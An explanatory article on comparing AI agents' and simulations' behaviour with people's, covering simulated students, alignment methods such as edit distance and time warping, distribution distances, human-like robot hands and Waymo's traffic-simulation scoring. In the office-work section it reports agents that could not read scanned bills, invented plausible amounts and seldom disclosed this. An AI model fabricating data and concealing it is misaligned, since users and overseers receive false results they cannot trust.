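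Many of the failures did not show up in the action frequencies. Of 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 41.8% still came within 0.02 of the right frequencies in total variation distance, and 62.1% came within 0.10. Suppose a player always copies the opponent's previous move, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The copier's frequencies will be the same as the opponent's. A model that mistakes the copier for a random player with those frequencies will reproduce them, but its moves will match the opponent's previous move only 37.5% of the time, whereas the copier's always do.

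Rules that depended on the last two rounds were harder. DeepSeek Reasoner still recognised the players well but less often followed their rules exactly. In a simpler task with a single sequence of letters, most models did much worse when each letter depended on the previous eight, and giving them the rule didn't reliably help.

When Wang and colleagues lengthened the games from 100 to 1,000 rounds, GPT-4.1's accuracy in identifying reactive players fell from 70% to 42%. A simple statistical program identified every player correctly at every game length, so the records contained enough information to do it.

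### Simulated students that lose their character

Drift did appear in *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated students working in two educational programs. In TugLet, students work out the physics of a tug-of-war by setting up contests and then predicting results. In PharmaSim, they question a mother and her baby in a pharmacy to find the cause of a breastfeeding problem. The data came from 249 real students in TugLet, where a typical run had 41 actions, and 234 in PharmaSim, where it had 31.

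Radmehr and colleagues sorted the students into behaviour profiles, six for TugLet and five for PharmaSim. One TugLet profile covers students who hardly experiment and advance by attempting the challenges. Another covers students who experiment heavily at the start, mostly without learning much from it. The researchers then had a language model play a student with a given profile. In the step-by-step version, before every action the model received the profile description, the current state and a summary of its behaviour so far. The alternative, ALPS, first plans a whole segment of the run, including how many experiments to do and how the segment should end. A second component then chooses individual actions to fit the plan. A typical TugLet run has only five segments.

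To look for drift, Radmehr and colleagues cut each run at ten points and used a classifier built from real students' runs to measure how well the run up to each point fitted the intended profile. Real students fitted their profiles better as their runs went on. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose step by step, the fit stayed flat or fell towards chance, which is 1 in 6 for TugLet and 1 in 5 for PharmaSim. With planning, the same model matched the real students' curve in TugLet and closed most of the gap by the end in PharmaSim. The fit should rise somewhat just because the classifier sees more of the run at each cut, but the step-by-step runs had the same advantage and didn't rise.

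Radmehr and colleagues also counted how many complete runs passed a stricter check, which they set so that every real student passes. A language model had to recognise the intended profile without seeing its label and find all of its typical behaviours in the run. Fixed rules also rejected runs with patterns that no real student had shown.

| Simulated student | PharmaSim, step by step | PharmaSim, planned | TugLet, step by step | TugLet, planned |
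|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 39.6% | 95.6% | 20.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on real runs | 53.2% | 72.7% | 19.2% | 47.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B also served as the judge, which could be a problem, but it agreed with human raters about the profile of every run they checked. Planning made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B. It made no reliable difference for the much smaller Qwen3-8B until Radmehr and colleagues trained that model on real students' runs. They also trained the step-by-step version on the same runs, which is a form of behaviour cloning, and fewer than one in five of its runs in TugLet passed.

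Planning improved the match to student profiles more than it improved the variety within each profile. In PharmaSim, the GPT-OSS runs with planning came close to only about 10% of the real students, averaged over profiles. In TugLet, only 11% of runs passed for the hardest profile, even with planning.

### When the two tests part

Rule-following held up over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, while simulated students lost their profiles within a few dozen actions, so length alone doesn't explain these results. The difference more likely comes from what the next choice depends on. Copying the opponent's last move requires knowing only that move. If the model gets one round wrong, the rule for the next round is unaffected, because the opponent in these games ignores what the copier does. A student's profile depends on totals and timing over the whole run, such as how much experimenting came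 early. A model that has experimented too little so far must detect the shortfall and make up for it, or the error stays in the run.

A model can also score well at prediction when the recorded history contains the results of someone else's learning, as the repetition model does. A tester can partly check for this without any free runs by separately scoring the trials on which people change their behaviour. In the example of the person who switches once, the repetition model gives that switch a probability of about 1%, but the average over all trials hides this. The check would have missed some failures because it uses human histories, and Centaur's worst runs came from histories it had produced itself, in which it had chosen the same machine dozens of times in a row.

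The tests agree more often when a model can't make the right choice even from a correct history, as with DeepSeek Chat in rock-paper-scissors. Low accuracy was informative there because the rule allowed only one move, whereas most people could have made several.

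## Aligning action sequences of people and computer-use agents

When an agent acts alone, its run rarely has the same number of steps as a person's. Comparing the two runs position by position soon goes wrong, because one extra click near the start shifts every later step. Sequence alignment pairs the steps that correspond and leaves the others unpaired. There are several alignment methods, and they use different definitions of a difference.

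### Edit distance

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose a person and an agent each have to find and save an article. The person searches, opens a result, reads it, goes back, opens another, reads that and saves it. The agent searches, opens a result, reads it and saves it. The distance is 3, because turning the person's seven steps into the agent's four takes at least three edits, and three deletions are enough.

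For longer runs we need a procedure. Write *d*(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the agent's first *i* steps and the person's first *j*. The last edit must be one of three kinds: drop the agent's step *i*, add the person's step *j*, or pair the two. So

$$d(i,j)=\min\big\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\,\big\}$$

where *c* is 0 if the paired steps are the same and 1 if they differ. Turning an empty run into one of *j* steps takes *j* insertions, which fills in the first row, and the first column works the same way. Every other cell then follows from its neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above left.

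| | (none) | search | open | read | back | open | read | save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| search | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| open | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| read | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| save | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The person's run goes across the top and the agent's down the side. The bottom right cell shows the edit distance, 3. Longer runs can require more edits, so researchers often divide the distance by the length of the longer run, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here the result is 3/7, or 0.43.

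If we first cut both runs to four steps, the length of the shorter one, they differ only in the fourth step, where the person goes back and the agent saves. The distance is then 1 (the bottom cell under "back" in the same table), and the normalised distance is 0.25. Cutting the runs removes the person's second article from the comparison, which is most of what the agent left out. Chi and colleagues cut runs in this way, and therefore warn that their distances must be read together with run length and outcome.

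Dividing by the wrong length can also hide extra steps. Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, examined a benchmark that counts how many opening steps of an agent's run match a reference and divides by the length of the reference. A run that completes the reference and then takes more steps gets a perfect score. This happened in 14% of 1,532 combinations of task and agent setup. When Zhang and colleagues divided by the length of the run or the reference, whichever was longer, a different setup came first.

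Edit distance also depends heavily on length, because it can't be smaller than the difference in length between the two runs. In the example, the runs have seven and four steps, so their distance of 3 is the lowest possible. In the office-work study by Wang and colleagues, an average human run had 981 actions and an agent's had 34, so the normalised distance would be about 0.97 even if all 34 matched. In *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) compared household robot plans written by language models with 40 written by people. They reported the edit distance along with the difference in length and a count of unshared actions that ignores order. Together, the three measures let a reader tell whether two plans differ in order, in content or only in length.

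An alignment can also leave it unclear where in a run the agent departed from the person. The three deletions in the example could be the person's steps 2 to 4, 3 to 5 or 4 to 6. Each choice leaves search, open, read, save and gives a distance of 3, so we can't say whether the agent skipped the first article or the second. Zhang and colleagues examined this ambiguity in 1,586 pairs of differing runs by coding agents, with one run in each pair made under altered conditions. In 55.9% of pairs, two equally valid rules for breaking ties gave different timings for the edits. The ambiguity was worse in runs dominated by one kind of action, which is a concern for computer use, where a run may consist mostly of clicks.

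### Longest common subsequence, weighted alignment and time warping

The *longest common subsequence* is the longest series of steps that occurs in both runs in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. We find it by filling in a similar table. When two steps match, the cell's value is one more than its diagonal neighbour's; otherwise, it is the larger of the values above and to the left. In the example, the longest common subsequence is the agent's whole run of four steps. Dividing its length by that of the shorter run gives 1, a perfect match, while dividing by that of the longer run gives 0.57. Dividing by the shorter length is suitable for checking whether an agent did everything in a checklist, because it ignores extra steps, but it is a poor way to check whether the agent explored as people do.

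Edit distance treats all substitutions alike, so replacing a click with a double click counts as much as replacing it with a deletion. In *weighted alignment*, the researcher sets a score for each possible pair of steps and a penalty for leaving a step unpaired. Needleman and Wunsch published the usual algorithm in 1970 for comparing proteins. It fills in a table like the others but finds the highest total score. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap, then report the share of positions in the best alignment that match. The two runs in the example have four matches and three gaps, so their total score is 1 and they match at 4 out of 7 positions, or 57%. A researcher can choose weights that barely penalize some differences, so a paper that uses weighted alignment should print the weights.

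*Dynamic time warping* has no gaps and can pair one step with several consecutive steps in the other run. Each cell is the mismatch cost of its two steps plus the smallest of the three neighbouring values. If a person scrolls four times and the agent once, the edit distance is 3 but the warping distance is 0. The article runs have a warping distance of 2, because the agent's single "read" can be paired with "read, back, open, read", where "back" and "open" are mismatches.

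This tolerance suits movements recorded many times a second, when people and machines do the same thing at different speeds. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) applies warping to labelled hand movements, and counts a robot hand as having reproduced a human movement if the normalised distance is below 0.3. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) computes separate warping distances for the situations that agents and people pass through and for their actions. The tolerance is riskier for computer use, because an agent that clicks the same unresponsive button 18 times has a warping distance of zero from a person who clicks it once.

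### The level at which steps are described

All four methods start from a list of labelled steps, and the labels can matter more than the method. Suppose the article runs come from a recorder that logs every key press. The person's search becomes nine key presses, while the agent's software enters the query in one step. The person's run now has 15 steps and the agent's still has four, so the distance is 11 and the normalised distance is 0.73. If we instead describe both runs as "find an article, save it", they are identical. The same behaviour has therefore given normalised distances of 0.73, 0.43 and 0, depending on how the steps are labelled.

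Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues studied this effect with 30 tasks, eight sighted people, eight blind people and two agents. One agent used a mouse and keyboard, and the other used a screen reader. The researchers calculated pattern scores by comparing how often sequences of one to three labels occur. They also aligned whole runs using Needleman–Wunsch scoring.

| Level of description | Alignment: agent and sighted people | Alignment: among sighted people | Patterns: agent and sighted people | Patterns: among sighted people |
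|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 34.7 | 52.9 | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Methods | 68.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goals | 74.4 | 72.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Sighted people use very similar short patterns of operations but arrange them differently, so when two people's sequences are aligned, they match at only about half of the positions. The agent's shortfall in operations is therefore smaller when measured by alignment than by patterns, though it is large on both measures. The shortfall is about three points on either measure at the level of methods, and it disappears at the level of goals.

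However, more abstract labels don't always make runs look more alike. The screen-reader agent scored 88.7 for patterns of operations against blind people, who scored 93.8 among themselves. One level up, where labels describe what an action does in the interface, the agent's score fell to 57.8 and the people's to 76.9 in the first of the study's two sets of scores. The agent scored close to the people at the lower level because nearly all of their actions there are labelled "keypress" or "shortcut". Those labels don't record which keys were pressed, and the agent used 102 different keys and shortcuts while the blind participants used 225.

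Some of the agreement on methods likewise comes from having few labels. The vocabulary has 13 methods, and "open" and "edit" make up about 55% of the method steps of both the mouse-and-keyboard agent and sighted people. If we drew one such step at random from the agent and one from a person, these two labels alone would make them match 17% of the time. Having few labels also raises the scores among people, so the comparison is fair, but such coarse labels make differences harder to detect. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tried to identify which of 18 people and agents had produced a run. They succeeded 25.4% of the time from operations, 43.3% from functions and consequences, and 13.0% from methods, where guessing would give 5.6%. For the agents' runs, success fell from 83.3% with functions and consequences to 20.0% with methods, so method labels leave out most of what makes an agent recognisable.

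In terminal programs, the result also depends on how actions are described. Hu and colleagues found that people were more similar to the agent than to each other by edit distance on raw keys (scores of 34.1 against 28.6 out of 100), but slightly less similar to the agent than to each other by longest common subsequence on classes of keys (60.1 against 62.7).

### What the agents left out

The agents in the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues left out correction, help-seeking and much of the tidying up that people did, such as closing spare windows. The method scores are little use for assessing correction, because the labelling model was told to count corrections, retries and recovery as part of whichever method they supported. An agent that never corrected anything could therefore still match people at that level. There is indirect evidence one level down. When something interrupted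 their typing, sighted people navigated next 47% of the time, compared with 2% for the agent, which nearly always selected something instead.

As evidence on help-seeking and tidying up, the researchers cite the number of distinct goals, which was 45 for the mouse-and-keyboard agent and 86 for sighted people. This comparison is weak because there were eight people and only one agent, so the people would have more distinct goals in total even if the agent behaved like a typical person in the group. The average number of goals per run is better evidence, at 1.17 for the screen-reader agent and about 1.5 for people.

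Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, assigned the method labels, so some differences may come from the labelling. The researchers checked 30 runs by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs for 79.5% of actions on average. Of 136 errors they examined, 93% concerned where one method ended and the next began. Such an error can create a difference because, if each segment counts as one step, splitting a segment in two adds a step to that run alone.

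Labelling errors can also hide differences. The model agreed with the researchers on 93.0% of actions in the agent's runs and 82.6% in sighted people's. With only five runs from the agent and ten from people, this difference may be due to chance. But if people's runs really are harder to label, and the errors are random, the errors would lower scores between two people more than scores between a person and the agent, because both people's runs would contain many errors. The gap between people and the agent would then look smaller than it is.

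### Matching the workflows of office workers and agents

In the office-work study, Wang and colleagues hired three qualified workers for each task and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models. They then turned each recording into a workflow, a list of steps with a written goal for each, rather than using a fixed list of labels.

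The procedure first splits a recording wherever the screen changes sharply, as measured by the mean squared difference between the pixels of consecutive screenshots. This produces too many pieces, since even zooming in changes the whole screen, so a language model merges neighbouring pieces that belong together. The model then writes a goal for each piece and groups the pieces into larger and larger steps, up to the whole task. To align two workflows, a language model proposes which steps correspond, and the researchers correct its matches by hand.

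Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and that 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. The high agreement in order is less surprising because the tasks largely dictate it, as when data must be loaded before it can be charted. The share of matched steps depends on which workers are compared. An appendix gives 74.6% for all pairs of a person and an agent, and 84.4% for agents that reached the end of the task paired with people who used no AI. Pairs of people matched on 83.5% of steps. Agreement was highest in engineering, at 90.0%, and lowest in design, at 72.1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. The researchers treat 50% as the level expected by chance, but matching procedures have no fixed chance level. Matching workflows from unrelated tasks would measure the chance level for this one.

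Most of the agreement disappears within matched steps, where agents shared 34.9% of the smaller steps with people who wrote programs and 7.1% with people who didn't. The agents followed much the same plan as people but carried it out differently, using programs in 93.8% of cases. People's choice of tools also affected agreement. Workers who handed an entire task to an AI tool matched independent workers on only 40.3% of steps, far less than the successful agents did. A human reference that mixes such workers with the rest would be hard to interpret.

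Labels written by a language model can hide invented data, which is more serious than hiding a choice of tools. In one task, an agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues found that agents seldom mention doing this, and that the step's written goal then often repeats the user's instruction, for example to extract data from the receipts. That goal would match the corresponding step of a person who had actually read the receipts.

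The researchers checked the goals against the recorded actions using a language model, which judged 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps consistent with their goals. The model agreed substantially with human judges (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers told it to accept any actions that attempted to make progress towards the goal, so a script that writes invented amounts into the right columns would probably pass. The alignment shows only that agents and people divided the work similarly.

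### Counting extra steps against one reference

A simpler comparison counts how many steps an agent took, regardless of which ones. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides a reference run for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need, checked each other's lists and tested them by carrying them out. The average per task ranged from 2.8 steps in an image editor to 13.2 in a spreadsheet. A second version counts all actions that a user could perform from the same screenshot as one step, which reduces the spreadsheet average to 4.5.

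The study scored 16 agents from their published runs. The score is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t\,\frac{\text{reference steps}_t}{\text{agent steps}_t}\right)\left(1-\frac{\text{average steps in failed tasks}}{\text{step limit}}\right)$$

where *r* is 1 if the agent completed task *t* and 0 if it failed. The best agent completed 41.4% of tasks but scored only 15.6%, or 9.6% with grouped steps. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary.

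Those two numbers are the success rate divided by each score (41.4/15.6 and 41.4/9.6), and they don't measure steps alone. An agent could complete 41.4% of tasks in exactly the reference number of steps and spend an average of 31 of the 50 permitted steps on the tasks it fails. It would score 41.4% × 0.38, or 15.7%. Dividing 41.4 by 15.7 would suggest that it took 2.6 times as many steps as needed, although it wasted none on the tasks it completed. The agents did waste many steps, but the ratio doesn't measure how many.

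In recordings of runs that the agent GTA1 failed after more than 50 steps, 66% of the steps were in loops where it repeatedly tried to click something and missed. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, it spent steps 23 to 41 in one such loop. An edit distance would count every repeated click, while dynamic time warping could compress the loop to almost nothing.

These figures describe agents from 2025, and newer ones do much better. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 agent configurations on 50 OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting scored 90.8%, above the benchmark's human reference score of 72.4%, and needed about 90 seconds and 5.9 batches of actions per task. The grouped reference runs in OSWorld-Human average between 2.0 and 4.5 steps, depending on the program. The two studies use different tasks and grouping rules, so we can't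 calculate a ratio from these numbers, but agents probably take far fewer extra steps than they did. The number of extra steps also depends on a model's reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 56.0 steps per task with low reasoning effort and 32.5 with medium, because with less reasoning it kept repeating actions that had failed.

A more basic limitation is that this kind of reference contains only one run. Abhyankar and colleagues chose the shortest route they could find, so a person who looked around first would also count as inefficient. They mostly excluded scripts as beyond a typical user, so an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a short program could need fewer steps than the reference and score above 1 on that task. An alignment method would count the same program as a large departure from the reference. We can't tell from either result whether the agent did the task in a way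 that some people do.

Several human runs make a better reference than one, but how they are combined matters. The agent that always takes the ten kettle shoppers' most common route has a normalised edit distance of 0 from the five who took that route, 0.20 from the three who filtered and 0.33 from the two who went back. If the only reference run came from one of the two who went back, the agent would look unusual even though it did what half of the shoppers did. Using the closest human run avoids this and gives a distance of 0.

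The agent's average distance from the ten shoppers is 0.13, and the average distance between two different shoppers is 0.19. By this measure, the agent is closer to people than they are to one another, because it takes the most common route, which is also close to the other two routes. Only a comparison of whole sets of runs, not this average, can show that the agent never filters or goes back.

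## Measuring distance between distributions of whole runs

The average distance between pairs of runs, which was misleading for the kettle shoppers, can mislead even when runs differ only in their number of steps. Suppose half of the people finish a task in 4 steps and half in 12, while an agent always takes 8. The agent and the people have the same mean, although no person takes 8 steps. The agent is 4 steps away from every person, so the average distance between the agent and a person is 4. Two people drawn independently take the same number of steps half of the time and differ by 8 otherwise, so their average distance is also 4.

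The average distance fails here because it hardly depends on what the agent does. An agent that always took 5 steps, or one that always took 11, would also be 4 steps from people on average.

### Wasserstein distance and energy distance

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average change that would turn the agent's distribution of runs into people's. If *X* is a human run, *Y* an agent run and *d* the distance between two runs, then

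$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(X,Y)\,]$$

In the example, half of the agent's runs must lose 4 steps and half must gain 4 to match the people's, so the Wasserstein distance is 4. This equals the average agent–person distance because the agent never varies, but the baseline is lower. Two large groups drawn from the same population have a Wasserstein distance near 0, even though two people drawn from it are 4 steps apart on average. Small groups differ by chance, so two groups of ten would have a Wasserstein distance of 1.4 on average.

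When a single number describes each run, the Wasserstein distance is the area between two curves:

$$W=\int |F(z)-G(z)|\,dz$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the share of human runs with a value of at most *z*, and *G*(*z*) is the same for the agent. The curves differ by one half between 4 and 12, so the distance is again 4. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) uses this formula to compare the edit distances of simulated players with those of people whose data was not used to fit the model. Different runs can have the same edit distance, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the runs are similar. With several features, the result also depends on their units. If a run's description includes its number of steps and its duration in milliseconds, the duration will largely determine the result unless the researcher rescales it.

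*Energy distance* corrects the average agent–person distance for the variety within each group:

$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')-\mathbb{E}\,d(Y,Y')$$

*X*′ is a second, independent human run, and *Y*′ is a second agent run. The example gives 2·4 − 4 − 0 = 4. For ordinary numbers, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

But rare, extreme behaviour may barely change the energy distance. Suppose people always take 8 steps, and the agent does too except in 1% of runs, where it gets stuck in a loop and takes 408. The Wasserstein distance is 4, as before, but the energy distance is only 0.08. For single numbers, the energy distance is twice the area under the *squared* gap between the curves, and squaring the gap of 0.01 reduces it to 0.0001.

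Energy distance can also fail when *d* is an edit distance, because the result can be negative. Say half of the people click and then type, and half type and then click. The agent has three equally common runs, "click", "type, type" and "click, type, click". Every agent run is one edit from every human run. Two independent human runs are 1 edit apart on average, and two independent agent runs are 4/3 edits apart. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1 − 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. Turning runs into numerical features first is safer.

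### Frequencies and similarities

*Jensen–Shannon distance* compares how often each category occurs. It averages the two distributions into a mixture *M* and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that mixture:

$$JS(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. It ignores how far apart the categories are. If people take 4 or 12 steps and an agent always takes 8, they have no category in common, so the distance is 1. An agent that took 5 or 13 steps equally often would also score 1, although its Wasserstein distance from people would be only 1 step.

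The distance also depends on the choice of categories. For the kettle shoppers and their agent, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.24 on pooled action frequencies and 0.56 on whole routes. Whole routes are more informative, but they work as categories only in short tasks. In a long task nearly every run is unique, so even two groups of people would score close to 1.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* uses a kernel *k*, a function that is large for similar runs and small for different ones:

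$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

If *k* is minus the distance, this is the energy distance. Another common kernel for numbers is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2σ²), where σ sets how far apart two runs can be and still count as similar. With σ = 2, the squared discrepancy in the 4-or-12 example is 1.23. With σ = 100 it is about 0.000002, because all the runs then count as almost the same. With the kernel *xy*, the discrepancy depends only on the means and is exactly 0. A small discrepancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel.

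### Classifiers and neighbourhoods

A researcher can also train a classifier to tell agent runs from human runs and test it on runs it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy sets a lower limit on the total variation distance, because that distance caps how often any guesser can be right:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 80% that holds up on enough new runs implies a total variation distance of at least 0.6. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the distributions are close, because the classifier may be bad. In the 4-or-12 example, a rule with one cutoff, such as "more than 6 steps means agent", is right 75% of the time, while a rule with two cutoffs is always right. High accuracy can also come from a trivial difference in recording, such as logging a person's typing key by key and the agent's as one step.

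*Density* and *coverage* answer two separate questions: whether the agent's runs fall where human runs lie, and whether the agent reaches all kinds of human run. Let *r* be the distance from a human run *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other human runs. This is the radius of that run's neighbourhood. With *n* human runs and *m* agent runs,

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{km}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[d(x_i,y_j)\le r_i]$$

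$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\min_j d(x_i,y_j)\le r_i\big]$$

Density is the average number of human neighbourhoods that each agent run falls into, divided by *k*. Coverage is the share of human neighbourhoods that contain at least one agent run. With *k* = 1, the kettle agent's coverage is 50%, because the agent never reaches the routes with filtering or going back. Radmehr and colleagues similarly counted how many real students their simulated ones came close to.

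Density and coverage both depend on *k*. Suppose five people take 4 steps, five take 12, and the agent takes 8. With *k* = 4, every neighbourhood has radius 0, so density and coverage are both 0. With *k* = 5, every radius is 8, so coverage rises to 100% and density to 2. Coverage also ignores how often each behaviour occurs. With enough runs, an agent that went back in only one run out of a thousand would cover the shoppers who went back.

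### What the features leave out

All of these measures compare descriptions of runs, so they miss any difference the descriptions leave out, even an important one. Suppose people read a contract and then sign it, while an agent signs it and then reads it. If the features are counts of each action in a run, the two descriptions are identical. The Wasserstein, energy and Jensen–Shannon distances are then all 0, as is maximum mean discrepancy with any kernel. No classifier can do better than chance, and density and coverage are perfect.

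Recording which action follows which would reveal the difference. A researcher could add many such features, but describing runs in more detail makes each one look more unusual, so the comparison needs more human runs.

### Simulated hands, scored and watched

If a measure captures human-likeness, people who watch the agents should tend to agree with it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding success, which can produce effective but strange movements. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* proposes a remedy called MAQ, which learns a small set of typical action sequences, each up to nine actions long, from recordings of people. The agent then chooses among these sequences.

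The researchers used a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. They kept three of each task's 25 human recordings for testing. They trained agents with three algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD, with and without MAQ, and added a behaviour-cloning agent. They measured each agent's distance from the test recordings by dynamic time warping and by Wasserstein distance. On their scale, 0 is a random agent's distance from the test recordings and 1 is the test recordings' distance from one another.

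Nineteen viewers also watched pairs of clips, one of a person and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought showed the person. An agent that moved exactly like people would fool them half the time. The scores below are for states, such as the positions of the hand and the object, averaged over the four tasks.

| Agent | Time warping | Wasserstein | Fooled viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.38 | 13% |
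| SAC | −0.49 | −0.17 | 19% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.08 | 24% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.63 | 0.64 | 32% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.59 | 34% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.61 | 39% |

Both the measures and the viewers' judgements ranked every agent with MAQ as more human-like than every agent without it, but the two rankings differed within each group. Among the agents without MAQ, IQL had the best scores but fooled viewers least often. Among those with MAQ, IQL again had the best scores, but RLPD fooled viewers most often. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each percentage for the viewers comes from at most 76 judgements.

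The distance scores and the viewers' judgements also differed on how close the best agents came to people. The human training recordings can be scored as if they were an agent, using the unscaled distances in the paper's appendix. They average about 0.62 for time warping and 0.70 for Wasserstein distance, well short of 1, probably because the researchers' figure for the test recordings includes each recording's distance of zero from itself. By time warping, IQL with MAQ was therefore as close to the test recordings as other people were, yet the viewers picked out the human clip 68% of the time.

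The Wasserstein scores probably don't compare distributions of whole runs. The paper reports a Wasserstein distance of 3.0 to 6.0 between the test recordings and themselves, depending on the task, but any distribution's distance from itself is 0. The researchers probably treated each run as a collection of moments, measured the distance between pairs of runs and averaged the results. Such a score ignores the order of moments within a run. It also shares the weakness of the average distance in the 4-or-12 example and can't show whether an agent's runs vary as people's do.

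Agents could also score well without finishing the task. IQL with MAQ scored 0.64 and 0.75 on the hammering task without ever driving the nail in. Every recorded person drove it in, taking 451 steps on average, but the simulation stopped the agents after 200.

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiMAQ, a successor to MAQ that divides the typical sequences into finer parts. The study used the same tasks and measures and recruited 22 viewers. Averaged over the tasks, each HiMAQ agent scored better than its MAQ counterpart and fooled viewers more often. But IQL again had the best time-warping score (0.67, against 0.62 for RLPD), while RLPD fooled more viewers (43% against 38%). Viewers said the IQL agents touched objects with a precision and force that felt mechanical, while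 the RLPD agents approached objects more gradually.

Luqman and colleagues ranked 25 runs of each agent by success and human-likeness and showed viewers clips from only the best five, whereas the scores described the agents' runs in general. An agent with five excellent runs and twenty poor ones could therefore do well with viewers but score badly. Viewers also judge one clip at a time, so they can tell whether a run looks human but not whether the agent's runs are as varied as people's.

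### Scoring simulated traffic against recorded driving

Developers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic, which should behave like real traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition for such simulations, run by the self-driving company Waymo. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and produce 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians respond to their own earlier movements, so these are free runs.

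Each opening has only one recorded continuation, so there is no human distribution for a single scene. Pooling all scenes would supply one, and some earlier studies used Wasserstein distance to compare pooled speeds. Montali and colleagues found such comparisons insensitive, possibly because errors in different scenes can cancel out. For example, simulated cars that stopped at green lights and drove through red ones might still have the right distribution of speeds overall.

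The challenge instead measures how probable the recorded driving is under the simulation. For a feature such as a car's speed, the scoring works as follows:

1. Put the car's simulated speeds from all 32 runs and all 80 time steps into a histogram.
2. For each recorded moment, look up the share of simulated speeds in the same bin as the recorded speed.
3. Average the logarithms of these shares over time and convert the result back into a probability.
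4. Take a weighted average over features, road users and scenes.

Pooling the time steps discards their order. Suppose a recorded car stands still for four seconds and then drives at a constant speed for four. If all 32 simulations copy it exactly, each of the two speeds makes up half of the histogram, so every recorded moment gets 0.5, as does the run overall. A simulated car that drives first and then stops also scores 0.5. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that simulations would not have to reproduce the exact timing of events. As a result, copies of the recordings scored only 0.722 in 2023, when the best entry scored 0.645 and random motion scored 0.155.

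Averaging probabilities over scenes can also reward too little variety. Suppose 70% of drivers yield in a certain situation and 30% don't. A simulator that matches these probabilities exactly scores 0.7 in 70% of scenes and 0.3 in the rest, or 0.58 on average. A simulator in which every driver yields scores about 0.70. In practice, variety raised scores in other ways. With one model, 32 varied runs per scene scored 11% better than 32 identical ones.

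The latest edition is from 2025. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, although the leaderboards remain open. The 2025 scoring uses ten features, including whether a car runs a red light, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which describes the runner-up, reports that SMART-R1 won with 0.7855 and the runner-up scored 0.7852. The fifteenth entry scored 0.7776. Later results are barely higher, at 0.7864 for *DecompGAIL* (2025) and 0.7865 for *AutoWorld* (2026). The scoring has changed since 2023, so a score above the old 0.722 doesn't mean that a simulation is more realistic than recorded traffic.

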